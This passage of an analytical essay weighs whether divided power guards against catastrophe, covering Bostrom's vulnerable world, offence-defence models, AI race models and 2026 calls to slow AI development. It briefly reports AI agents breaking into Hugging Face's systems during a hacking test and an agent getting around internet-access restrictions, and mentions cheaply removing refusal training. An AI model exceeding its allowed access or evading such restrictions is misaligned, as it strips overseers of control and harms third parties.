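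This arithmetic assumes that destructive people are as capable as anyone else. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, observes that most groups that have wanted to end the world were not especially competent. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that recruited more than 10,000 people, was an exception. It had members with scientific training and ran programmes to make chemical and biological weapons. Its attacks in the 1990s killed dozens of people at most, far fewer than it hoped. So at least one organised group has wanted to cause mass destruction and had some of the skill to do it. It failed in large part because the weapons were hard to make and spread.

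Easy bombs are only one kind of vulnerability. Bostrom describes four.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make |
| 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer |
| 2b | Very many actors have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
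| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it because they expect it to be beneficial | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

Divided power is more to blame for some of these than for others. Under Type 0, a united world would make the same mistake, since everyone would agree to go ahead. In Type 2b, no single actor can do much harm, but nobody can make all the others stop. Types 1 and 2a are the serious problem for the argument from pluralism, because a decision by one government or one small group may be enough to cause the catastrophe.

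In Bostrom's Type 1 scenarios, a weapon can be dangerous because it is extremely easy to make or because each use does extreme harm. He imagines that five moderately skilled people could build one crude nuclear device in a year. Some cities might be lost, but most would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

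Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it doesn't. His threshold for "devastation" is the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade, which is well short of extinction. People have recovered from disasters about that bad, including the Black Death, so the hypothesis could be true without any invention causing an irreversible catastrophe. A reader could also accept the hypothesis and still reject the remedies Bostrom considers, which involve world government and far more surveillance.

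The usual reply is that people deal with the dangers of new technology as they appear. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and treaties have helped keep the number of nuclear states small. Nielsen thinks this works for almost all inventions, but only if dangers grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Occasionally people act in advance. Some biologists had been working towards mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the normal ones and which immune systems might not recognise. In 2024 many of them joined other scientists in publishing a warning in *Science*, and they publicly gave up the work. Mill and Popper valued this kind of self-correction. But the warning protects people only if every laboratory with the necessary skill heeds it.

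### Can many defenders stop one attacker?

One group with a terrible weapon might not cause a catastrophe if everyone else can stop it or limit the harm. Whether they can depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to cause a given harm compared with how hard it is to prevent it. Military analysts often express this as a ratio of spending. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spent $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1 and defence has the advantage.

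Suppose a hundred actors have equal resources and one of them attacks the rest. Together, the other 99 have 99 times the attacker's resources. If they cooperate and are willing to use those resources, they can protect themselves when preventing the harm takes fifty times as much as causing it, but even perfect cooperation isn't enough when it takes two hundred times as much. A peaceful majority therefore makes the world safer only if defense doesn't take too many more resources than attack, and technology determines how many more it takes.

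The balance can change even when nobody invents anything new. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that it can depend on how much both sides invest. Their clearest example is a search for flaws in software. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found and fixed it. Suppose a program has $N$ flaws, the attacker finds $A$ of them at random, and the defender independently finds $D$. The attacker can then expect to have this many usable flaws:

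$$A \times \frac{N-D}{N}$$

If there are ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws, meaning flaws the defender has missed. If each finds five, the figure rises to 2.5. If each finds nine, it falls to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. Extra effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, but helps the defender once each side has found most of the flaws.

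Land invasions can follow the same pattern. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each wide enough for 1,000 attackers, and the attackers lose two soldiers for each defender they overcome. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it guards every crossing equally. If both armies have 2,000 soldiers, there are 200 defenders at each crossing. The attacker sends 1,000 soldiers to each of two crossings, loses 400 at each, and gets 1,200 through. If both armies have 5,000 soldiers, there are 500 defenders at each crossing and nobody gets through.

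In both examples the defender eventually wins because the number of gaps is limited and defence is strong wherever it is present. Garfinkel and Dafoe think these conditions may hold for defence against drone swarms but probably not against missiles. Even for software, the model assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search. If they add flaws faster than defenders can find them, the attacker will always have flaws to exploit.

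The result also depends on whether defenders make the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that leading technology companies can be expected to invest in defence, but many other organisations may not. A theft from one careless company's bank account may do little harm to anyone else, but if a careless organisation stores dangerous pathogens, everyone else's safety depends on the worst-defended laboratory.

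Biology looks worse for defenders than software does. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, while a new vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time as the disease spreads. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of AI models that predict how proteins behave. Even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one, so having the best technology would not guarantee protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One study is weak evidence for such an important claim, but few people seem to argue that defence is ahead.

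In a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack, *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds that both are best off when defence has a large advantage. They are worst off when offence has a moderate advantage, because they then have to spend heavily to deter attacks, and any wars are large. When offence has a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be quick and less destructive. This is somewhat reassuring for states that fight over territory, but not if the attacker wants to kill as many people as possible or releases something that nobody can control.

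### Defence without central control

People can try to shift the balance towards defence whichever side is ahead, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that this is more useful than trying to decide who has the advantage. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes a general version of this approach in *d/acc* (2025). It involves speeding up technologies that protect more than they harm, and choosing ones that don't require anyone to hand more power to a central authority. The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

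Buterin thinks free and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. When it is hard, he expects either a catastrophe or a strongman who offers protection and never gives up power. Spreading powerful technology widely without improving defence might prevent one group from ruling everybody, but it doesn't remove this danger. He is equally wary of central control in the name of safety, because a central authority can make the mistake itself. He points out that during the Covid pandemic the World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and that research funded by major governments may have caused the outbreak. The origin of the virus is still in dispute, but the WHO's delay is enough to support his point.

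He describes an imaginary outbreak in 2042. Most buildings filter their air, and people carry cheap devices that detect the new virus. About 60% of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay home if they test positive. The outbreak dies away within two months, although nobody is forced to do anything.

Rough figures show why this could work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and clean air halves that to 1.5. If 60% of people then take precautions that stop them from passing the virus on, the average falls to 0.6, and the epidemic shrinks even if the other 40% ignore the advice. Real precautions are less reliable, but a defence like this doesn't need to be perfect or to identify the attacker. It also works against many diseases at once, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas a vaccine usually works against one.

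Some defensive research will also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that an AI system built to counter a threat may also help people create it. Air filters are unlikely to have this problem, but a program that finds software flaws clearly does, since anyone can use it to look for flaws in other people's software.

Timing is a more serious difficulty. Buterin says the most compelling criticism he has received is that AI as capable as people might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that, while rebuilding the world's defences could take half a century. In response, he would first make people who use, supply or develop AI legally liable for the damage it does. If he thought that wasn't enough, he would want the ability to shut down 90% to 99% of the world's computing power for a year or two. In one version, a chip in industrial AI hardware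 would stop the hardware from running without weekly approval from three international bodies. So even a committed decentraliser would accept a central power to shut down computing in an emergency, because one actor might otherwise cause the catastrophe before anyone else's defences were ready.

### Would many AIs restrain a dangerous one?

When OpenAI began in December 2015, two of its founders, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, told the journalist Steven Levy that wide access to AI would make people safer. Altman argued that most people are good and together can contain the few who aren't, and he thought it likely that many AIs would stop the occasional bad one in the same way. Musk said the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible.

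Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied the same month in *Should AI Be Open?* He accepted that sharing AI would prevent anyone from dominating the world with the only copy, provided AI improved slowly and was easy to control. But if it improved very quickly, the first highly capable system might have no rivals close enough in ability to restrain it. He also argued that publishing all the research would let the most careless developer set the pace, because somebody would always be willing to build the next system without first making it safe. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, answered a similar objection in an email that the company later published. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer.

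A related argument is that the risk of catastrophe grows with the number of organisations developing advanced AI. Each new system might have dangerous goals, so each is like a draw from Bostrom's urn. If every project has an independent 5% chance of producing a system that ruins everyone, the risk is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six. This differs from the unilateralist's curse, which comes from different opinions about the same act. Here the developers could all agree that the risk is 5%, and the total danger would still be greater because they take that risk several times. More projects may also give thieves more chances. If a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the only advanced system, but a 33% chance of stealing each of three because it targets each less closely, the chance of at least one theft rises from 50% with one system to 70% with three.

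A single organisation also takes a risk each time it builds a new system, so shutting down its rivals reduces the risk only if fewer dangerous systems are built in total. More projects mean more attempts to make AI safe. One project might find a reliable method, or show convincingly that the usual methods are dangerous, and the others could then adopt the method or heed the warning.

Suppose each of five projects has an independent 40% chance of building a safe system. The chance that at least one succeeds is 92%, compared with 40% for a single project, but the chance that all five succeed is only 1%. Five projects are therefore much better than one if a single safe system can protect everyone from the others, and much worse if a single dangerous system can ruin everyone despite the others. So the two sides disagree mostly about the offence-defence balance. The figures also depend on the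 projects failing independently, which is doubtful when companies build their systems in similar ways.

Both sides could be right at different times. Today a badly behaved AI system can do real damage, but people can usually respond, and having several competent developers probably helps. If future systems could design weapons that nobody can defend against, having many developers would become dangerous. Even somebody who prefers several projects to one might think two safer than six.

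In the interview *Plural AI* (2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam defends wide access to AI. He considers concentrated power the greatest risk, a view he connects with his family's experience of dictatorship in Egypt. He compares AI to the printing press and the internet rather than to nuclear weapons, and points out that in 1501 Pope Alexander VI wanted full control of the presses because they could spread evil as well as useful books. Naam expects attacks on software to get worse soon, but thinks defence has the advantage in the long run if defenders everywhere have good tools. He would also like developers to use one another's AI systems to check their own.

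Comparing AI to the printing press is helpful for some dangers. Printed books helped to cause wars of religion and witch-hunts, but the harm took years, and other people could print replies. No single pamphlet could kill a whole population. AI will resemble the press as long as it mainly helps people to write, learn and argue. If it also gives any user the abilities of a team of expert weapon designers, the comparison fails, because people can't stop a pathogen by publishing a reply.

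Naam says he would change his mind if he came to think that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk." This condition leaves out part of the danger, because a system that could end civilisation only with human help might still count as safe to share. Nielsen argues that the power AI gives people matters most, whether or not anyone loses control of the AI. An obedient system could help a member of a doomsday cult, and developers can't rely on training their systems to refuse, since others can remove that training. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an openly available model much more helpful to somebody seeking a pandemic virus.

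Another problem is that evidence of a system's danger may arrive only after its release. Developers who limit access can still release the system later if it turns out to be harmless, but they can't take back published copies if it turns out to be dangerous. This favours caution about the most capable systems, though not permanent secrecy, and it doesn't require that only one company have them. The strongest evidence for Naam's position would be a demonstration that defenders with similar systems can stop the worst attacks, especially biological ones.

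### Can fragmented power destroy the world?

Some defenders of pluralism claim that a small group can't destroy a world with fragmented power. They count nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as concentrated power, since each lets a few people do enormous damage. This makes the claim true by definition, because any group that could destroy the world would count as a concentration of power. Fragmentation protects the world only while no fragment has the means to destroy it.

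Having many independent governments or companies does not guarantee protection when one of them is enough to cause the catastrophe. People use "decentralisation" both for dividing a government's powers, which leaves each official able to do less, and for giving everyone a dangerous technology, which leaves each person able to do more. They sometimes treat the good record of divided government as evidence for spreading the technology.

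Reducing the harm each actor can do can conflict with limiting the number of actors able to cause a catastrophe. For example, Russia and the United States own close to nine-tenths of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. If a hundred states shared the warheads equally, each would have about 120. No state could then do as much harm alone as Russia or the United States can today, but a hundred governments, instead of nine, would be able to start a nuclear war.

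## Do technological races defeat the protection?

In a technological race, unlike in the earlier examples, an actor's chance of making a ruinous error depends on how many rivals it has. Rivals in such a race benefit from finishing first and can move faster by giving up safety, so competition may make each of them more careless. A race can also spread a new technology widely before anyone finds its faults, leaving too few people unharmed to correct them.

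### When a technology spreads faster than its faults appear

Survivors can correct an error only if enough of them have not yet made it themselves. For a technology with a hidden fault, this requires

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{respond}} < T_{\text{spread}}$$

where $T_{\text{detect}}$ is the time people need to find the fault, $T_{\text{respond}}$ is the time they need to remove it, and $T_{\text{spread}}$ is the time until so many actors use the technology that society could not recover if they all failed.

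Suppose 64 firms supply a country's electricity, and the country can cope as long as fewer than half of them fail. One firm installs new control software with a hidden fault, and the number of firms using it doubles every month, reaching 32 after five months. If engineers take three months to find the fault and one more to remove it, only 16 firms have the software by then. Now suppose the software and the engineers are the same, but competition is fiercer and the number of firms using the software doubles every two weeks. All 64 firms have it after twelve weeks, before anyone has found the fault.

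The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and then in dozens of other countries. Doctors did not establish until 1961 that it caused severe birth defects, and by then it had harmed about 10,000 babies. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence. Having several regulators helped because one of them was slow to approve the drug. If they had all been competing to approve drugs quickly, their independence would have protected people much less.

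### Rivals who cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how racing affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, though the model fits other technologies too. Each of the $n$ teams has a capability $c$, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is $c - s$, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster for everyone with probability $1 - s$.

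A team with capability 1.4 and safety 0.9 scores 0.5 and loses to a less capable team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.5, which scores 0.7. The winner's AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the other teams. If $e = 0$, it doesn't care who wins, and if $e = 1$, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

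Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of a rival is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But if it wins, a disaster is now more likely by $\varepsilon$, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the cost balance when

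$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at total safety if this formula gives more than 1. With five teams, $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With two teams, it is zero.

If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability $x$ chooses $s = x/(en - e + 1)$, up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk, because they are unlikely to win otherwise.

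If every team knows the others' capabilities, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, $\Delta$. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. It would rather let the leader win if $(1-e)s$ is at least $s - \Delta$, so the leader can raise its safety to $\Delta/e$ without being overtaken. Against a bitter enemy ($e = 1$), a leader with an advantage of 0.3 takes a 70% risk of disaster, while one with an advantage of 1 or more takes none.

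When $\mu = 2$, the most capable possible team leads the least capable by twice what a team can gain by abandoning every precaution. In that case, these formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, $e = 1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 20% | 44% | 45% |
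| 5 teams, $e = 1$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely. The number of teams matters even though only one AI is ever built, so this danger is separate from the danger that each new project is another draw from the urn. However, adding teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With $\mu = 10$ and $e = 1$, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

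Most surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues find that the teams are always safest when they know nothing. Sharing everything can be safer than each team keeping its knowledge private, if both $\mu$ and $e$ are low.

The risk can remain substantial even when $e$ is small, as it arguably should be if the disaster is human extinction, since hardly anyone would think a rival's success nearly as bad as that. With five teams that know one another's capabilities, $\mu = 2$ and $e = 0.1$, the chance of disaster is about 12%. The leading two of five teams are often close together, and then even mild enmity is enough to make the leader cut corners. The model also assumes that every team estimates the danger correctly, and a team that underestimates it will take more risk.

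### What difference does luck make?

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If their scores are $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first state wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1} + e^{mk_2}}$$

where $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718, and $m$ measures how decisive a lead is. If $m = 1$, a state that is ahead by 0.5 wins 62% of the time. If $m = 10$, it wins more than 99% of the time. The earlier model is the extreme case in which $m$ is infinite.

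Luck generally makes the race safer, because cutting corners does less to improve a state's chance of winning. It also affects whether states are safer knowing each other's capabilities. States that learn they are far apart have less reason to cut corners, while states that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead. Openness between rivals is therefore dangerous mainly when a tiny lead would almost decide the race. In the main example, the added danger in close races outweighs the added safety in uneven ones only if $m$ is above about 6, at which point a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time. Below that, states that know each other's capabilities are safer than states that know only their own.

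Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser tests its technology too and may cause a disaster. Both states then take less care, because a state that is careful bears all of the lost speed but gets only part of the benefit.

They think nuclear physics became more dangerous as it became more predictable. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on both sides were still publishing important results. By 1942 the British and American governments were confident that a bomb was possible, and they worked fast and in secret. This fits the model, but the war would explain the secrecy just as well.

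### When would rivals choose to slow down?

In these models each side chooses only once, but real rivals can watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances steadily, at a fraction $g$ of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

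A firm's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ when it advances at full speed and shrink at rate $\beta$ when its rival does. If both race, profits therefore grow at $\alpha - \beta$. If both keep pace with safety research, they grow at only $g(\alpha - \beta)$, but there is no risk. Starting level with safety research, both firms do better by pacing when the effective yearly risk from racing, $\lambda$, satisfies

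$$\lambda > (1-g)(\alpha - \beta)$$

Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Pacing is then more profitable only if racing carries a risk of disaster above 10% a year, or 63% over ten years. Firms that care only about profit would accept any smaller risk. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

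The firms may race even when both would gain from pacing. A firm that is sure its rival will race regardless would lose profits by stopping, and the danger would remain. Of the two patterns, only racing is stable at low levels of risk, and only pacing is stable at high levels. In between, either can persist, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is also harder if firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm that secretly races can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

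*Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same economists, studies how quickly each of two firms detects that the other has stopped, when a firm that stops can't start again. If detection is too slow, both may go on until disaster is certain. They always do if they strongly suspect each other of being irrational and unable to stop. Faster detection doesn't always help, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can therefore destroy an agreement, though much faster detection would restore it.

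Rivals can also trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the side that is behind gives up one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside authority to enforce it, since a side that cheats loses the other's cooperation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly this way, by promising access to civilian nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons.

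### The calls to slow down in 2026

Recent statements by AI company leaders provide a rough test of these models. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said a deal to pause would be very hard to enforce.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused training on its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it prepared new safeguards. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

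On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for companies to slow down together. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that he blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom". In 2023 he didn't think a slowdown made much sense, because models were too weak to act on their own or do much damage. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* says he now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time well.

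Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support international work on the tools needed for a slowdown.

Some commentators questioned Amodei's motives, and critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies from competition. China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. President Donald Trump said on 29 September that he would never "stifle" AI.

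The companies also disagreed about what they could do without the government. Amodei wanted exemptions from antitrust law, which bars rivals from colluding and might forbid them to agree on a slower pace. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said they could begin without exemptions or new legislation. He promised to match Amodei's offer to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Such access doesn't limit anyone's speed, but if the evaluators publish their findings, it could make hidden progress easier to detect, which both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers treat as important.

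In late September OpenAI said it would again pause training of its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. So a leading company can stop alone, at least for a short time and after a frightening incident of its own. But a pause of a few weeks barely reduces a company's lead, so it is weak evidence about whether the company would stop for a year while its rivals continued. The evidence that companies can slow down together is even weaker. By early October they had agreed that they should, which removes one reason to distrust each other, but a company that intended to keep racing could have said the same.

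### Outcomes that nobody chose

A race ends when somebody wins, but ordinary competition can go on indefinitely and change a whole society without any one actor making an obvious mistake. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies starting to use AI to advise their managers. Companies that let it make more of the decisions work faster, and the rest fall behind unless they do the same. Eventually the automated companies trade mostly with each other. They also sell people wonderful goods at very low prices, so it is hard to prove in court that they are harming anyone. Countries that regulate them strictly lose business to countries that don't. By the time everyone understands that these companies are using up the land, water and air that people need, they are too well defended and too necessary to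 shut down.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another, banks automate themselves, but the ending is the same. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than persuading one person to leave it. Similarly, fixing or closing one dangerous company would not help much if another took its place.

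If AI systems destroyed the air their owners breathe because they disobeyed, the problem would be faulty AI and not competition. But faithful systems could also do this, because their owners may have told them to act faster and consult them less to keep up with rival owners. Each owner would prefer that everyone slowed down, but any who did so alone would fall behind. This explains how people might lose control gradually. It is less clear why nobody would strike a bargain once the danger to their lives was plain, so the explanation depends on their noticing too late.

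Competition favours whatever helps an actor grow or win, so it protects people only when safety also helps an actor do that. In Bostrom's account of a divided world, states that make ruinous choices fall behind their rivals, as the Soviet Union did because of its planned economy, whereas in Critch's story cautious actors fall behind.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives farming as an earlier example. Early farmers were worse fed and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers usually won when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although few people would have chosen this if given the choice. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition leads to an outcome almost nobody would have chosen.

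Three things could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but make life worse. States could agree among themselves not to adopt them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors, as the Andaman Islanders did while no farmers could reach them by sea. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, it is at least as likely as all three being missing. Someone who thinks each is 70% likely to be missing, given that the ones before it are, should put the chance at 34% or more (0.7³). Assadi gives no estimate, and argues only that a person must be very confident about at least one of the three to dismiss the possibility.

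People today keep many customs that seem to put them at a disadvantage, which suggests that competition is not so powerful. Assadi replies that this may be temporary, because most people now live well above subsistence and technology changes too fast for the most competitive way of life at any one stage to displace the others. If growth and invention eventually stop, the most competitive way of life will have time to spread.

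An evolutionary future need not be bad. Farming eventually made cities, writing and modern medicine possible. But there is no reason to expect the most competitive way of life to be the best one. Bostrom has suggested an extreme case in which digital minds compete for work until they stop being conscious, because consciousness does not make them more productive. Allan Dafoe uses the term "value erosion" for the permanent loss, through competition, of most of what the future could have been worth. A plural society has no obvious defence against it, since every actor may be behaving sensibly given what the others do. A world government might stop it, but could become a permanent tyranny.

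### Do rivals keep one another careful?

Competition can also make people safer. Rivals have the skill to find faults in one another's work and a good reason to announce them. Elon Musk has proposed that AI companies let competitors examine their models before release. The Hugging Face attack shows the value of outside observers. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. But Hugging Face noticed because the agents had already attacked it. Rivals can't inspect systems that a company keeps to itself, and they may exaggerate the faults they find.

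Careless companies may also lose customers and lawsuits. In 1952 the British manufacturer de Havilland put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service. Two Comets broke apart in flight in early 1954, and investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue. De Havilland's rivals learned from the findings, and Boeing, a later entrant, took most of the market. Critch mentions research on industries where companies have raced towards higher standards. Where accidents are visible and limited and customers can go elsewhere, correction can work roughly as it should under the argument from pluralism.

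Liability works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a plan with a 1% chance of doing $50 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives it a reason to spend up to $5 billion on avoiding the risk, a hundredth of the expected damage. If the disaster is human extinction, the threat has no force because nobody would be left to sue.

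Some races also rest mostly on false beliefs about a rival. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the United States hurried to catch up, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the Americans had more than 1,000. Better information might have prevented some of this buildup, but a false belief that a rival is ahead can make people just as reckless as a true one.

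People may also keep racing after they learn that their rival has stopped. Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. Germany had given up any large-scale attempt in 1942, and Allied investigators found evidence of this in late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards because his reason for joining was gone. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

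## Can one group take control of a plural society?

The winner of a race may be able to stop anyone from competing with it again. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that it threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. The American government never did. But until 1948 it had a few dozen bombs at most, and a government with a bigger lead and fewer scruples might make such a threat.

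Pluralism can protect a society from a mistake only if the actors who could correct it still exist when somebody makes it. Having many actors today doesn't guarantee that. An actor that gets far enough ahead in wealth, arms or information can conquer, buy or outlaw the rest. The result is concentrated control, in which one person or small group can override everyone else.

### How rivals disappear

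In the third century BC, seven main states were fighting over China. Between 230 and 221 BC, one of them, Qin, conquered the other six one by one. The six had allied against Qin several times, but Qin broke up their alliances with bribes and separate deals.

A state can be outnumbered by its rivals combined and still conquer them one at a time. If one state has 150,000 soldiers and six others have 100,000 each, the six together have four times as many as the leader. But if the leader takes over the army of each state it conquers, it has 350,000 soldiers against 400,000 after two conquests, and 450,000 against 300,000 after three. The others have to unite before the third conquest, when most of them have lost nothing yet and each would prefer somebody else to do the fighting.

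Rivals sometimes unite against the strongest state. A coalition of European states drove Napoleon from power in 1814, after several earlier coalitions had failed. In 2007, the political scientist William Wohlforth and colleagues studied eight international systems covering more than two thousand years and found no overall tendency towards a balance of power. Rivals restrained the strongest state in some systems and fell under its rule in others.

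A lead in wealth could have the same effect without a war. If a country with a quarter of the world's output grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 5%, it would produce half of the world's output after about five years and 90% after about fifteen. No large economy has grown that fast, though some researchers think advanced AI could make it possible.

A group within a country can also remove its rivals. In January 1933, Germany had many political parties, powerful trade unions, elected state governments and thousands of newspapers. Hitler's party had never won a majority in a free election. In March he got parliament to pass a law that let his government legislate without it, and by mid-July his party was the only legal one.

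### Why a world tyranny might not end

A plural society that falls under concentrated control suffers a disaster, but it may recover. The Qin dynasty collapsed about fifteen years after uniting China, and Hitler's regime lasted twelve years. The loss of pluralism is irreversible only if it leads to lock-in, a state of affairs so stable that later generations cannot change it.

Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, asks what ended the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century and whether a future one could avoid ending the same way. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet and Chinese regimes survived, but both became much less murderous after Stalin died in 1953 and Mao in 1976, because their successors were less enthusiastic about terror.

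Caplan therefore thinks a totalitarian regime will last only if each leader can find a successor who is just as committed. Contact with freer countries makes this difficult, because the people most likely to inherit power are also among the most likely to travel abroad, read foreign reports and start to doubt the system. Mikhail Gorbachev visited western Europe several times in the 1970s, and later wrote that the trips had made him wonder why people at home lived worse. A regime could keep its future leaders ignorant, but would then fall behind its rivals.

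A totalitarian government of the whole world would not have this problem because, like any singleton, it would have no rivals to invade it, overtake it or show its officials a better example. Its subjects would also have nowhere else to go. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, objects to world government in general because people harmed by its policies could not "vote with their feet".

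Caplan repeats his estimate at Econlib (2008), giving a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. In the essay he says the chance would rise to 25% if the number of independent countries fell to one, and drop to 0.1% if the number did not fall at all. The last figure is low partly by definition, because a world government can hardly arise while there are as many countries as before. The 25% is more informative, because it means that Caplan, who admits he is guessing, thinks even a united world would probably avoid lasting totalitarian rule.

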